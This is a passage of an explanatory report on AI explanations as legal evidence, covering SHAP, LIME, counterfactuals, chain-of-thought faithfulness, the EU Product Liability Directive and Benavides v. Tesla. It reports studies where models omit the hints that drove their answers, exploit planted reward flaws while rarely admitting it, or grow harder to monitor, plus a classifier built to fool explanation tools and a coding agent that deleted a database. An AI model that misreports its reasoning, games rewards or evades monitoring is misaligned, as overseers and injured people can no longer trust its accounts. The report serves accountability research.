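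The phrase "without the camera" also has to be defined, because the software always needs a picture as input. SHAP usually substitutes pictures from other occasions, which somebody has to choose, and averages the results. Suppose an expert chooses pictures from busy streets, many of them showing pedestrians. The score with only the real radar reading might then be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the score with neither real reading 0.1 instead of 0. The radar would now get 0.5 and the camera 0.4, so the radar would rank as the more important sensor even though the bus and its decision have not changed.

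LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the input and records the program's answer to each. It fits a simple weighted sum to those answers, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs on the same decision can give different weights. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, adds that two nearly identical inputs can receive very different explanations even when the program makes the same prediction for both.

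### The smallest change that would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to find one without revealing how the program works. If the program *f* received the input *x* and the person wanted the result *y′*, a computer searches for the altered input *x′* that solves

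*min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The squared term measures how far the new result is from the wanted one. The computer keeps raising its weight, *λ*, until the result is close enough. The other term is the distance between the real input and the altered one:

*d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k*

*MAD_k* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, a measure of how much that feature usually varies. Dividing by it makes changes in centimetres comparable with changes in lux. Suppose the bus would have braked at once if the cyclist's box had been 15 cm narrower or the street 600 lux brighter. If the deviations are 10 cm and 300 lux, the distances are 1.5 and 2, so the method reports the narrower box because its distance is smaller.

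That report would be true, but it would favor the developer because it makes the cyclist's luggage sound like the cause of the crash. The method can vary only the program's inputs, so it cannot show whether the bus would have braked if the training data had contained more loaded bicycles, which is what the cyclist's lawyer wants to know.

There are also usually many true counterfactuals to choose from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 for each person in a standard set of German credit records with 20 features per person. A bank could give a rejected applicant a counterfactual about her savings and leave out one about her age.

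Wachter and colleagues had warned against a related mistake, which is to conclude that race was irrelevant to a decision because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Each counterfactual describes only one of the ways to change the result. If a counterfactual changes a person's race, however, the decision depended on race. Counterfactuals also depend on the formula used to measure their distance from the person's actual data. When the researchers tried a simpler formula on a small network that predicted law students' grades, it produced counterfactuals that changed students' race to values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although race could only be 0 or 1 in the data.

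### When the other side supplies the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, such as an engineer debugging her own software, from adversarial ones, such as a lawsuit against a company. The engineer wants the most accurate explanation, but the company has reason to prefer the one that is hardest to challenge. To show how much choice the company has, the researchers applied four explanation methods to the same prediction by the same model. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of the 12 features, while a method called DiCE gave the most to the ninth. No test can establish which was right, because a complicated model has no single correct division of credit among its features.

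They also trained one model to detect breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so that it learned nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, which is a more serious problem for using SHAP as evidence than their previous result.

Deliberate manipulation can make explanations even more misleading. One program built by Slack and colleagues rated real defendants in Florida as high-risk purely because they were African American. To hide this, the researchers trained a detector to distinguish real records from the altered copies that explanation methods create, so the program could switch to a different rule for the copies. LIME then ranked an irrelevant, made-up feature as the most important for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. The disguise also changed some decisions, so the version built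 to fool SHAP matched the openly racist program's decisions for only 91% of defendants.

An expert with access to the code could find such a switch, and a court could punish the company for it, but choosing the most convenient of four respected methods leaves no such trace. Courts could limit that choice by having both sides agree on the method, its settings and the comparison data before anyone sees a result.

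### When an explanation carries information

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an explanation reveals about the program's other decisions if the company is honest and the calculation is exact. It compares all the programs that could have made the decision with those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second group can produce fewer patterns of decisions than the first on some random sample of other cases.

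For complicated programs, most popular methods fail this test. A decision tree of unlimited depth can contain exceptions so narrow that it produces any required SHAP values, whatever it decides in the sampled cases. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help. SHAP becomes informative once the recipient knows the tree's depth is limited.

A counterfactual is informative even for a complicated program if it is guaranteed to be the closest one, because then no smaller change would have altered the decision. Practical search programs find a nearby counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest. For a small program, a solver like the one in soid could provide that guarantee by proving that no smaller change would have made the bus brake.

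These results cover data in tables, not pictures or text, and the test is strict because it measures only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. An explanation that fails it may still give an engineer a useful clue, but an expert witness needs stronger evidence to tell a court how the program would have treated other cyclists.

People who want to overturn a decision need something else again. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider a rejected borrower who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That is odd enough to suggest that the model is wrong about somebody like her, but her own rejection may still be correct. They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing it:

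- Other models that are just as accurate and well founded would have approved her.
- The bank had wrong information about her, and the correct information would have changed the result.
- The bank ignored further facts that would have changed it.

The cyclist could use the first kind of evidence. If an equally accurate model recognises her as a cyclist, her lawyer could propose that model as a reasonable alternative design.

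### Testing a chain of thought by planting a reason

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so, unlike a SHAP value, the text can influence the action. The chain of thought may also be the only evidence of how an agent interpreted what it read, as in the EchoLeak case.

To test whether such text is faithful, researchers need to know the true reason for an answer, so they plant one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks, with prompts in which either the user suggested a wrong answer or the correct option in every worked example was (A). These nudges lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the nudge.

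Both models were old-fashioned by later standards, because nobody had trained them to reason at length. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two that had such training:

1. The researchers asked a question and recorded the model's answer.
2. They asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it.
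3. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they took the hint as the cause, with a correction for switches that happen by chance.
4. They checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a computer system, Claude acknowledged using it 41% of the time and R1 19%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a planted flaw gave points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

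A court should therefore give a damaging chain of thought more weight than an innocent one. If an agent writes that a key belongs to another project and then uses it, the text is good evidence that this information was available to the model when it acted. Failure to mention where the key came from is weak evidence at most, because models often omit what influenced them.

These experiments are limited because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, while a long and difficult task may require it to write out its reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that models have difficulty hiding reasoning they need to complete a task. On this view, an agent's plan for a complicated break-in would probably appear in its chain of thought, even if a small bias would not.

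### How long will the text stay useful?

That argument weakens as models learn to reason more without writing it down, and to control what they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models still had little of this control. By November 2026, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that better base models can reason more without a chain of thought, and that some later training can increase models' control over the text. It predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way.

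The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion in December from tests of unreleased models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The evidence that models can control their reasoning text comes from tests in which they were explicitly told to leave things out, so it does not establish how often they do this in ordinary use.

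Developers may be able to slow or reverse this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final output. The training improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning text researchers had deliberately made less useful, and in unaltered models. But a chain of thought can predict an answer very well and still leave out the hint that caused it, so this training does not fully solve the problem in the hint experiments.

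An injured person may never see the original text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of what AI companies offered in May, OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of the reasoning, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A second model writes the summary from the first model's account of its reasoning. Even an operator that saved everything it received may hold only a summary, while the developer has the original.

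O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise models in exchange for greater capability. Similarly, in a negligence claim, a court could ask whether a developer took reasonable care if it knowingly chose a training method that made an agent's reasoning unreadable when a practical alternative existed.

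### Reading the computation itself

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the model instead of the text it produces. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that learns to detect a particular concept from those numbers. Engineers could train one to detect people and apply it to the bus's recording of the cyclist. If it detected a person, the network had picked up information about her but lost it before choosing the label "litter". That would suggest that the fault lay in the network's training rather than the camera.

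However, a probe can detect information that the network never used. To show that the information mattered, engineers have to change it and check whether the output changes. If strengthening the signal for "person" changes the label to "cyclist", they have found a cause within the network. They still would not know whether anyone at the company knew about the fault.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced which concepts in the substitute activated which others, and checked the results by suppressing or strengthening those concepts in the original model. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which matched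 how people write about addition but not what the model had done.

Evidence of this kind could expose a false explanation in court. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they applied it to a substitute that does not behave exactly like the original. An agent's run also involves far more text than an arithmetic problem.

### What error rate would a court need?

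American federal courts set no fixed threshold for reliability. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether experts have tested and peer-reviewed a method, its known or potential error rate, the standards controlling its use, and how widely specialists accept it. In 2025 a committee of the federal courts proposed a similar test for machine output that a party offers without an expert.

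The acceptable error rate for a test of a model's internal state depends on the other evidence and the standard of proof. Suppose such a test detects 90% of the cases in which an agent had represented an action as forbidden. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate at which a positive result, combined with the other evidence, would still meet the standard of proof.

| Probability from the other evidence | To make it more likely than not | To make it 95% likely |
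|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 90% | At most 4.7% |
| 10% | Below 10% | At most 0.5% |

Courts do not put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", so the 95% is only an illustration. If the other evidence is weak, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could help win a civil case but would fall far short in a criminal one. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, researchers would need about 600 tests without a single false alarm, all on cases where they knew the truth. They can create such cases by planting a reason, as in the hint experiments, but a method that works on planted reasons may do worse on natural ones.

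Lie detectors, which are used to infer what a person knows from internal signals, give reason for caution about doing the same with an autonomous system. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on lie-detector evidence in military trials, partly because experts did not agree that it was reliable.

### Programs with their goals written down

The reasons for some agents' actions can be found without a separate method. In a belief-desire-intention program, the developer writes explicit rules that select a plan from the agent's current beliefs and goals. Vincent Koeman, Louise Dennis and colleagues (2019) used such a program to build a version of the "why-did-you-do-that" button that the IEEE drafters had suggested. Their version explains an action by looking up the recorded beliefs, goals and plans that led to it.

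If the bus's planner worked this way, its record might contain the belief "litter ahead", the goal "keep to the timetable" and the rule "do not brake for litter". That explanation would be faithful because those three entries selected the action. An engineer could delete the rule and confirm that the bus brakes. But the belief was false, and it came from a neural network with no rules to look up. The record could therefore explain the planner's decision completely without explaining why the network reported litter, which is the main question in the cyclist's case.

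Leonelli proposes a similar division for decisions such as eligibility for benefits. A language model would read the application, and a Bayesian network would make the decision. The network is a diagram of facts linked by probabilities that experts set in advance, so an applicant could challenge a specific link. The proposal is only a design, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating free text into the diagram's categories remains an unsolved problem. If the language model misread an applicant's income, the decision would be based on the wrong figure even if the network's calculations were correct.

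### "People are unreliable too"

A company can fairly point out that human witnesses also misreport their own reasons. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. This result is close to that of the hint experiments, yet courts still let people testify about why they acted.

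Courts have safeguards against false explanations from human witnesses. Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying under oath, the other side can cross-examine them, and jurors have a lifetime of experience in judging human excuses. The threat of prosecution does not apply to a model, and its fluency does not show that it is accurate. Bordt and colleagues add that people have a reason to explain themselves honestly when they will need others to trust them again, a reason that a company dealing with a claimant only once may lack.

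A model's misleading way of explaining itself can also recur in every case that involves that model, whereas a driver's mistaken account affects one trial. And a company can generate a hundred explanations in private and offer the court only the best one, while a lawyer who did the same with a human witness would risk a charge of tampering.

Investigators can rerun an autonomous system with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a human witness. If the system's explanation names a cause, they can therefore test it by changing that cause and checking whether the system's decision changes. A company that offers its system's explanation in its defence should have to let the other side run that test, just as a party that calls a witness has to let the other side question that witness.

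## Who must hand over the evidence, and what if they do not?

An outside expert can rerun a system or test its explanation only if the company agrees or a court makes it cooperate. The cyclist whom the driverless bus hit bears the burden of proof, but she has only her medical bills, a police report and perhaps a video from a street camera, while the developer has the log, the test results and the program. Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that this imbalance has long held back legal claims about sophisticated technology. A legislature can order companies to disclose their records and tell courts to presume a defect when a company does not, and the European Union has chosen to do both.

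### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December.

The directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. As long as a manufacturer controls the product's software, it is also liable for defects that it introduces in an update or leaves in place by not supplying a necessary safety update.

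Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or destroyed data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for such purposes. So PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its database, would get nothing under these rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

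To help with the burden of proof, the directive contains five rebuttable presumptions.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
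| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

### The cyclist's claim

Suppose the bus entered service in Hungary in 2027 and the cyclist sues its developer there. Before the court orders any disclosure, she has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her injuries alone will not be enough, but a video showing that she was in plain view for the last 20 metres would help, as would reports of other buses of the same model braking late for loaded bicycles.

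The court can then require the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The log from the minute before the crash and the results of any tests with bicycles should easily qualify. The entire training data might not qualify, unless the test results gave her expert a reason to examine it.

Trade secrets are not exempt from disclosure, though the developer will probably object that some of this evidence is secret. The court has to consider the developer's interest in confidentiality when it decides what to order, and can then protect whatever the developer must reveal, for example by letting only named lawyers and experts see it. The court can also order the developer to present the evidence in a form people can easily understand, which matters most for data from inside a neural network.

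If the developer discloses the log, the cyclist learns about the litter label and the one-second wait. She can then argue directly that a bus that mistakes a person for litter is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

If the developer refuses to hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the bus was defective. The claimant must still show that the defect caused her injury. The court can presume this too if the injury is typical of the defect, but it cannot easily judge that without knowing what the defect is. It would therefore help her to describe the defect herself, as a failure to brake reliably for cyclists.

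The outcome is less clear if the developer deleted the log before she sued. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the articles on disclosure and proof do not specify how long a company must keep its records. The developer would argue that it withheld nothing. She could reply that the deletion made proof excessively difficult, but to use that presumption she must still show that a defect was likely.

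Accepting "likely" may be a large concession in some countries. German judges, for instance, normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, a stricter standard than the English and American "more likely than not".

If the court presumes both a defect and causation, the developer could try to prove that the crash would have happened anyway. But given the stopping distances, an immediate response would have saved her even with the worn brakes. The developer also cannot deduct a share for the bus company's poor maintenance, because a third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. It would have to pay her in full and then try to recover part of the money from the bus company. The court could, however, reduce her award if she was riding without a rear light.

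The developer can also defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This would be hard to prove if a competitor's software already recognised cyclists with large boxes.

The directive does not make clear whether the cyclist's expert may run the bus's software herself. A stored copy of the program is arguably evidence the developer already has. But a new test with a smaller box would produce evidence that does not yet exist, and courts will have to decide whether they can order the developer to allow the test.

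### How many countries are ready?

The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

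Germany has since passed its law, according to the governing coalition's announcement in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Bundestag vote was scheduled for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. Austria has been slower, and five days before the deadline Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found no government bill in its parliament.

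If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, and she may have a claim against the state for her loss. A cyclist hit in Vienna could therefore have a harder case than one hit by the same model of bus in Budapest.

The national laws also differ, although states generally may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may make that presumption easier to obtain. Finland also denies manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

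The European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have given courts similar powers to order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and to presume causation. Without it, someone who sues a careless operator rather than a manufacturer depends on national rules of evidence.

### The AI Act's duties to log and explain

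Disclosure is of little use if nobody kept a record. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets safety requirements for AI, requires record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
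| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Operator | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 86 | Operator | Explain, on request, the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

A person has the right in Article 86 if a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

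High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them by amending the Act through a package called the AI omnibus. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed provisions, but it depends on the high-risk category they define, so people may find it hard to use before December 2027.

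Even then, these duties will do little for the cyclist. The Act leaves road vehicles to separate approval rules, and only obliges the Commission to take requirements such as Article 12 into account when it writes new rules for them. Article 86 is meant for decisions such as refusing a loan, not for braking late. Ordinary coding agents are not usually high-risk systems, so the Act would not have required anyone to log what the PocketOS agent did.

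The six-month minimum is also much shorter than the time people have to sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company could delete a log after seven months, if that counted as a suitable period, and receive the claim two years later. Keeping the logs of reported accidents until the deadline for claims has passed would close most of this gap.

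### What counts as "meaningful information"

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has serious effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. A counterfactual explanation,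 showing how different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough.

The Court held that the company did not have to give the customer everything, but could not decide for itself what to keep secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her right against the company's. National law cannot exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

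The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. But a lender can choose among explanation methods and counterfactuals, so its explanation could be clear enough for the Court and still omit the reason most useful to the customer. The ruling sets no technical test for faithfulness. An authority that has the program could test the explanation by rerunning the program, but a customer who receives only a letter cannot.

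### The missing snapshot in *Benavides v. Tesla*

American courts depend less on presumptions and more on discovery, in which each side can request evidence from the other, question its witnesses under oath, and go to the judge if it refuses a request. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can punish a party that disobeys an order by making it pay costs, barring its evidence, treating a disputed fact as proved or deciding the case against it. If a party permanently loses electronic data it should have kept, the judge can tell the jury to assume the data were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive the other side of them.

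*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how this works with vehicle data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car with a young couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly injured. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that McGee was supposed to supervise, but the same dispute over evidence could arise with a driverless car.

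After the crash, the car packed its sensor and Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sent it to Tesla. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out what happened when the victims' side asked for it:

1. From May 2023, the claimants requested the crash data and a video showing what the car had detected. Tesla searched its servers using two identification numbers, did not find the snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent it.
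2. In May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no further data.
3. In August 2024, the claimants obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol.
4. After a joint inspection that October, their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that it had held the data from the start.

The recovery owed a lot to luck. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had marked its own copy for deletion, and that a hacker working for the claimants found the key data within minutes in a forensic copy of the computer's contents. He had strongly opposed Tesla's proposal to switch the computer on, which might have overwritten the data. He said Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today.

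The claimants accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against it outright, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused both requests in April 2025. She called Tesla's failure negligent but did not find enough evidence that it was deliberate, and noted that the claimants had the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the claimants' costs of obtaining and testing the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

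Under the European directive, a court would not have had to decide whether Tesla acted deliberately, because a failure to disclose is enough to presume a defect. The claimants would probably not have needed that presumption once they had the snapshot. But it would have protected them if the car's computers had been scrapped in 2019. In that case, proving intent under the American rule might have been impossible.

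Both sides used the recovered data at trial, but it did not settle who was to blame. The video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path through where the couple stood. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that an attentive driver could have reacted, while the claimants' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

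Other records concerned Tesla's design choices. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Autopilot locked out drivers who ignored its warnings, but only until they shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had been locked out 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash. An expert for the claimants gave the jury an alternative design to consider, saying that a longer lockout would have prevented the collision.

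### The award and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury valued the full losses at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Under the European directive, the driver's fault would not have reduced the manufacturer's liability, so Tesla could have owed the entire $129 million, but the directive provides only for compensation.

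Nobody knows how much the missing data influenced the jury. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", but Tesla called it irrelevant in its motion for a new trial. If the source was right, the damage to Tesla's credibility hurt the company far more than the judge's order did.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending that summer. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also objects to any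 duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agreed with the Chamber, claimants would find it harder to use a car's records to argue for a better design.

### Britain assigns the duties in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a vehicle goes on the road. A company that wants approval for a self-driving vehicle must become its "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. If nobody on board is in charge, as on the driverless bus, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

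The Act lets the government require these companies to collect and share data. Companies that give regulators false safety information or withhold required information commit a crime, and the penalties are heavier if this causes death or serious injury. A developer that hides a known fault risks losing a lawsuit in the EU, while in Britain its senior managers may also face prosecution. The government still has to write much of the detail and plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

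The British approach helps the cyclist because she could claim from the bus's insurer under the 2018 Act without first finding out which company made the mistake. But the new duties to provide information are owed mainly to regulators. If she wanted the log herself, she would still have to ask a court for it.

### Should the burden of proof move?

A developer can usually investigate its own product more cheaply than an injured person can. Moving the burden of proof to the developer also weakens the incentive to lose records, which exists for any company whose records would show a fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careless developer faces €1 million claims and would lose 80% of them with a complete log but only 30% without one. Keeping the log then costs it an average of €500,000 per claim. If a missing log triggers a presumption of defect and the developer loses 90% of the cases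 without one, it does better to keep the log.

The same rule can be harsh on a careful developer whose recorder fails. With a complete log, the developer might have lost only 10% of its cases, but the missing log is the evidence it needs to rebut the presumption. Courts could reduce this unfairness by accepting other proof, such as records from a separate system, and by asking whether the developer had a sensible backup.

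Manufacturers also worry about the overall cost. Germany's Bundesrat (2026), which represents the states, raised concerns about the financial burden on manufacturers, particularly component makers. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, from the country's chambers of commerce, expects more lawsuits. The directive offers some relief by exempting free and open-source software developed outside a business and by letting a small software supplier agree with its customer that the customer will not recover the cost of a claim from it. Strict liability also shifts existing costs, since without compensation the cyclist pays for the crash herself.

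Secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not to withhold it from everyone. Some risk remains even if only a neutral expert may examine the bus's program, because the experts who understand driving software often work for competitors, and a court cannot make them forget what they have seen.

The argument about innovation divides the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets rules for how companies should prevent harm, and it gives injured people no general right to compensation.

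Liability could still discourage useful products. If driverless buses caused fewer injuries than human drivers but their developers faced much larger awards for each injury, some developers might not sell them, and more people would be hurt. This is a stronger argument against very large punitive awards than against disclosure, since a company can produce a log under court order at little cost if it has kept the log in a usable form.

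## Who should investigate when an autonomous system causes harm?

A court that obtains the bus's log will use it to decide whether the developer owes the cyclist money. The court will rarely tell the developer how to repair the software that misclassified her as litter, and the case may take years while other buses of the same model keep running. Aviation, railways and hospitals therefore hold separate safety investigations to stop the same accident from happening again.

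### Two inquiries into one accident

Winfield and colleagues describe a safety investigation as a way for investigators to determine what happened, why, and what people should change. In a trial, the court examines the first two questions only as far as the legal claim requires, and may never consider the third.

| | Safety investigation | Civil trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A public body, or the organisation where the accident happened | The injured person |
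| Causes of interest | Anything that somebody could change, including rules and staffing | Acts and defects for which a defendant is legally responsible |
| Witnesses | Speak on the understanding that nobody will use their words to punish them | Face questions from the side they may harm |
| Result | Recommendations | A judgment, often with compensation |

After Uber's test car hit a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, there was a prosecution and a safety investigation. The safety driver pleaded guilty, and the prosecution did not examine the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot punish anyone, found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second. The board named the driver's inattention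 as the probable cause, but also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, as well as Arizona's lack of oversight.

### Why aviation keeps blame out

Under the international rules for air accidents, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. This is mainly to encourage candour, since a mechanic who skipped a check is more likely to admit it to someone who cannot pass the admission to her employer or a prosecutor. According to Winfield and colleagues, airlines apply the same principle internally by separating their safety teams from line management and keeping what those teams learn out of disciplinary proceedings.

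The separation is only partial. European law lets national authorities release protected records if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, claimants suing for damages can use the NTSB's factual reports but not its conclusions about probable cause. A bereaved family therefore gets many of the facts but still has to prove the cause in court.

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang traced the history of cockpit automation and the American lawsuits that followed crashes. As autopilots took over more of the flying, people credited the technology for safer flights but still held the crew responsible for accidents. As early as 1949, a federal court in Ohio ruled in *Brouse v. United States* that the people in charge of a plane on autopilot still had to keep a constant lookout.

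That is fair where a pilot had time to notice a problem and the means to correct it, but less so in an emergency like Air France flight 447. Court records also leave out claims that companies settled, so the history cannot show how often manufacturers paid. The history still gives investigators a reason to keep looking at the design and the company after they find a human mistake.

### A framework for robot accidents

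Most robots have no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate accidents. If a care robot in England fails to call for help, a family could complain to the social care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but Winfield and colleagues doubt that either has the expertise to investigate. Otherwise, the family can only ask the manufacturer. Winfield and colleagues want such regulators to set up branches for robot accidents and, in the meantime, to collect statistics on accidents and near misses.

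Their framework has four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, carrying out remedies. The second stage uses why-because analysis, in which investigators list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but did not, and draw a diagram linking each fact to its causes. They check each link with the but-for test.

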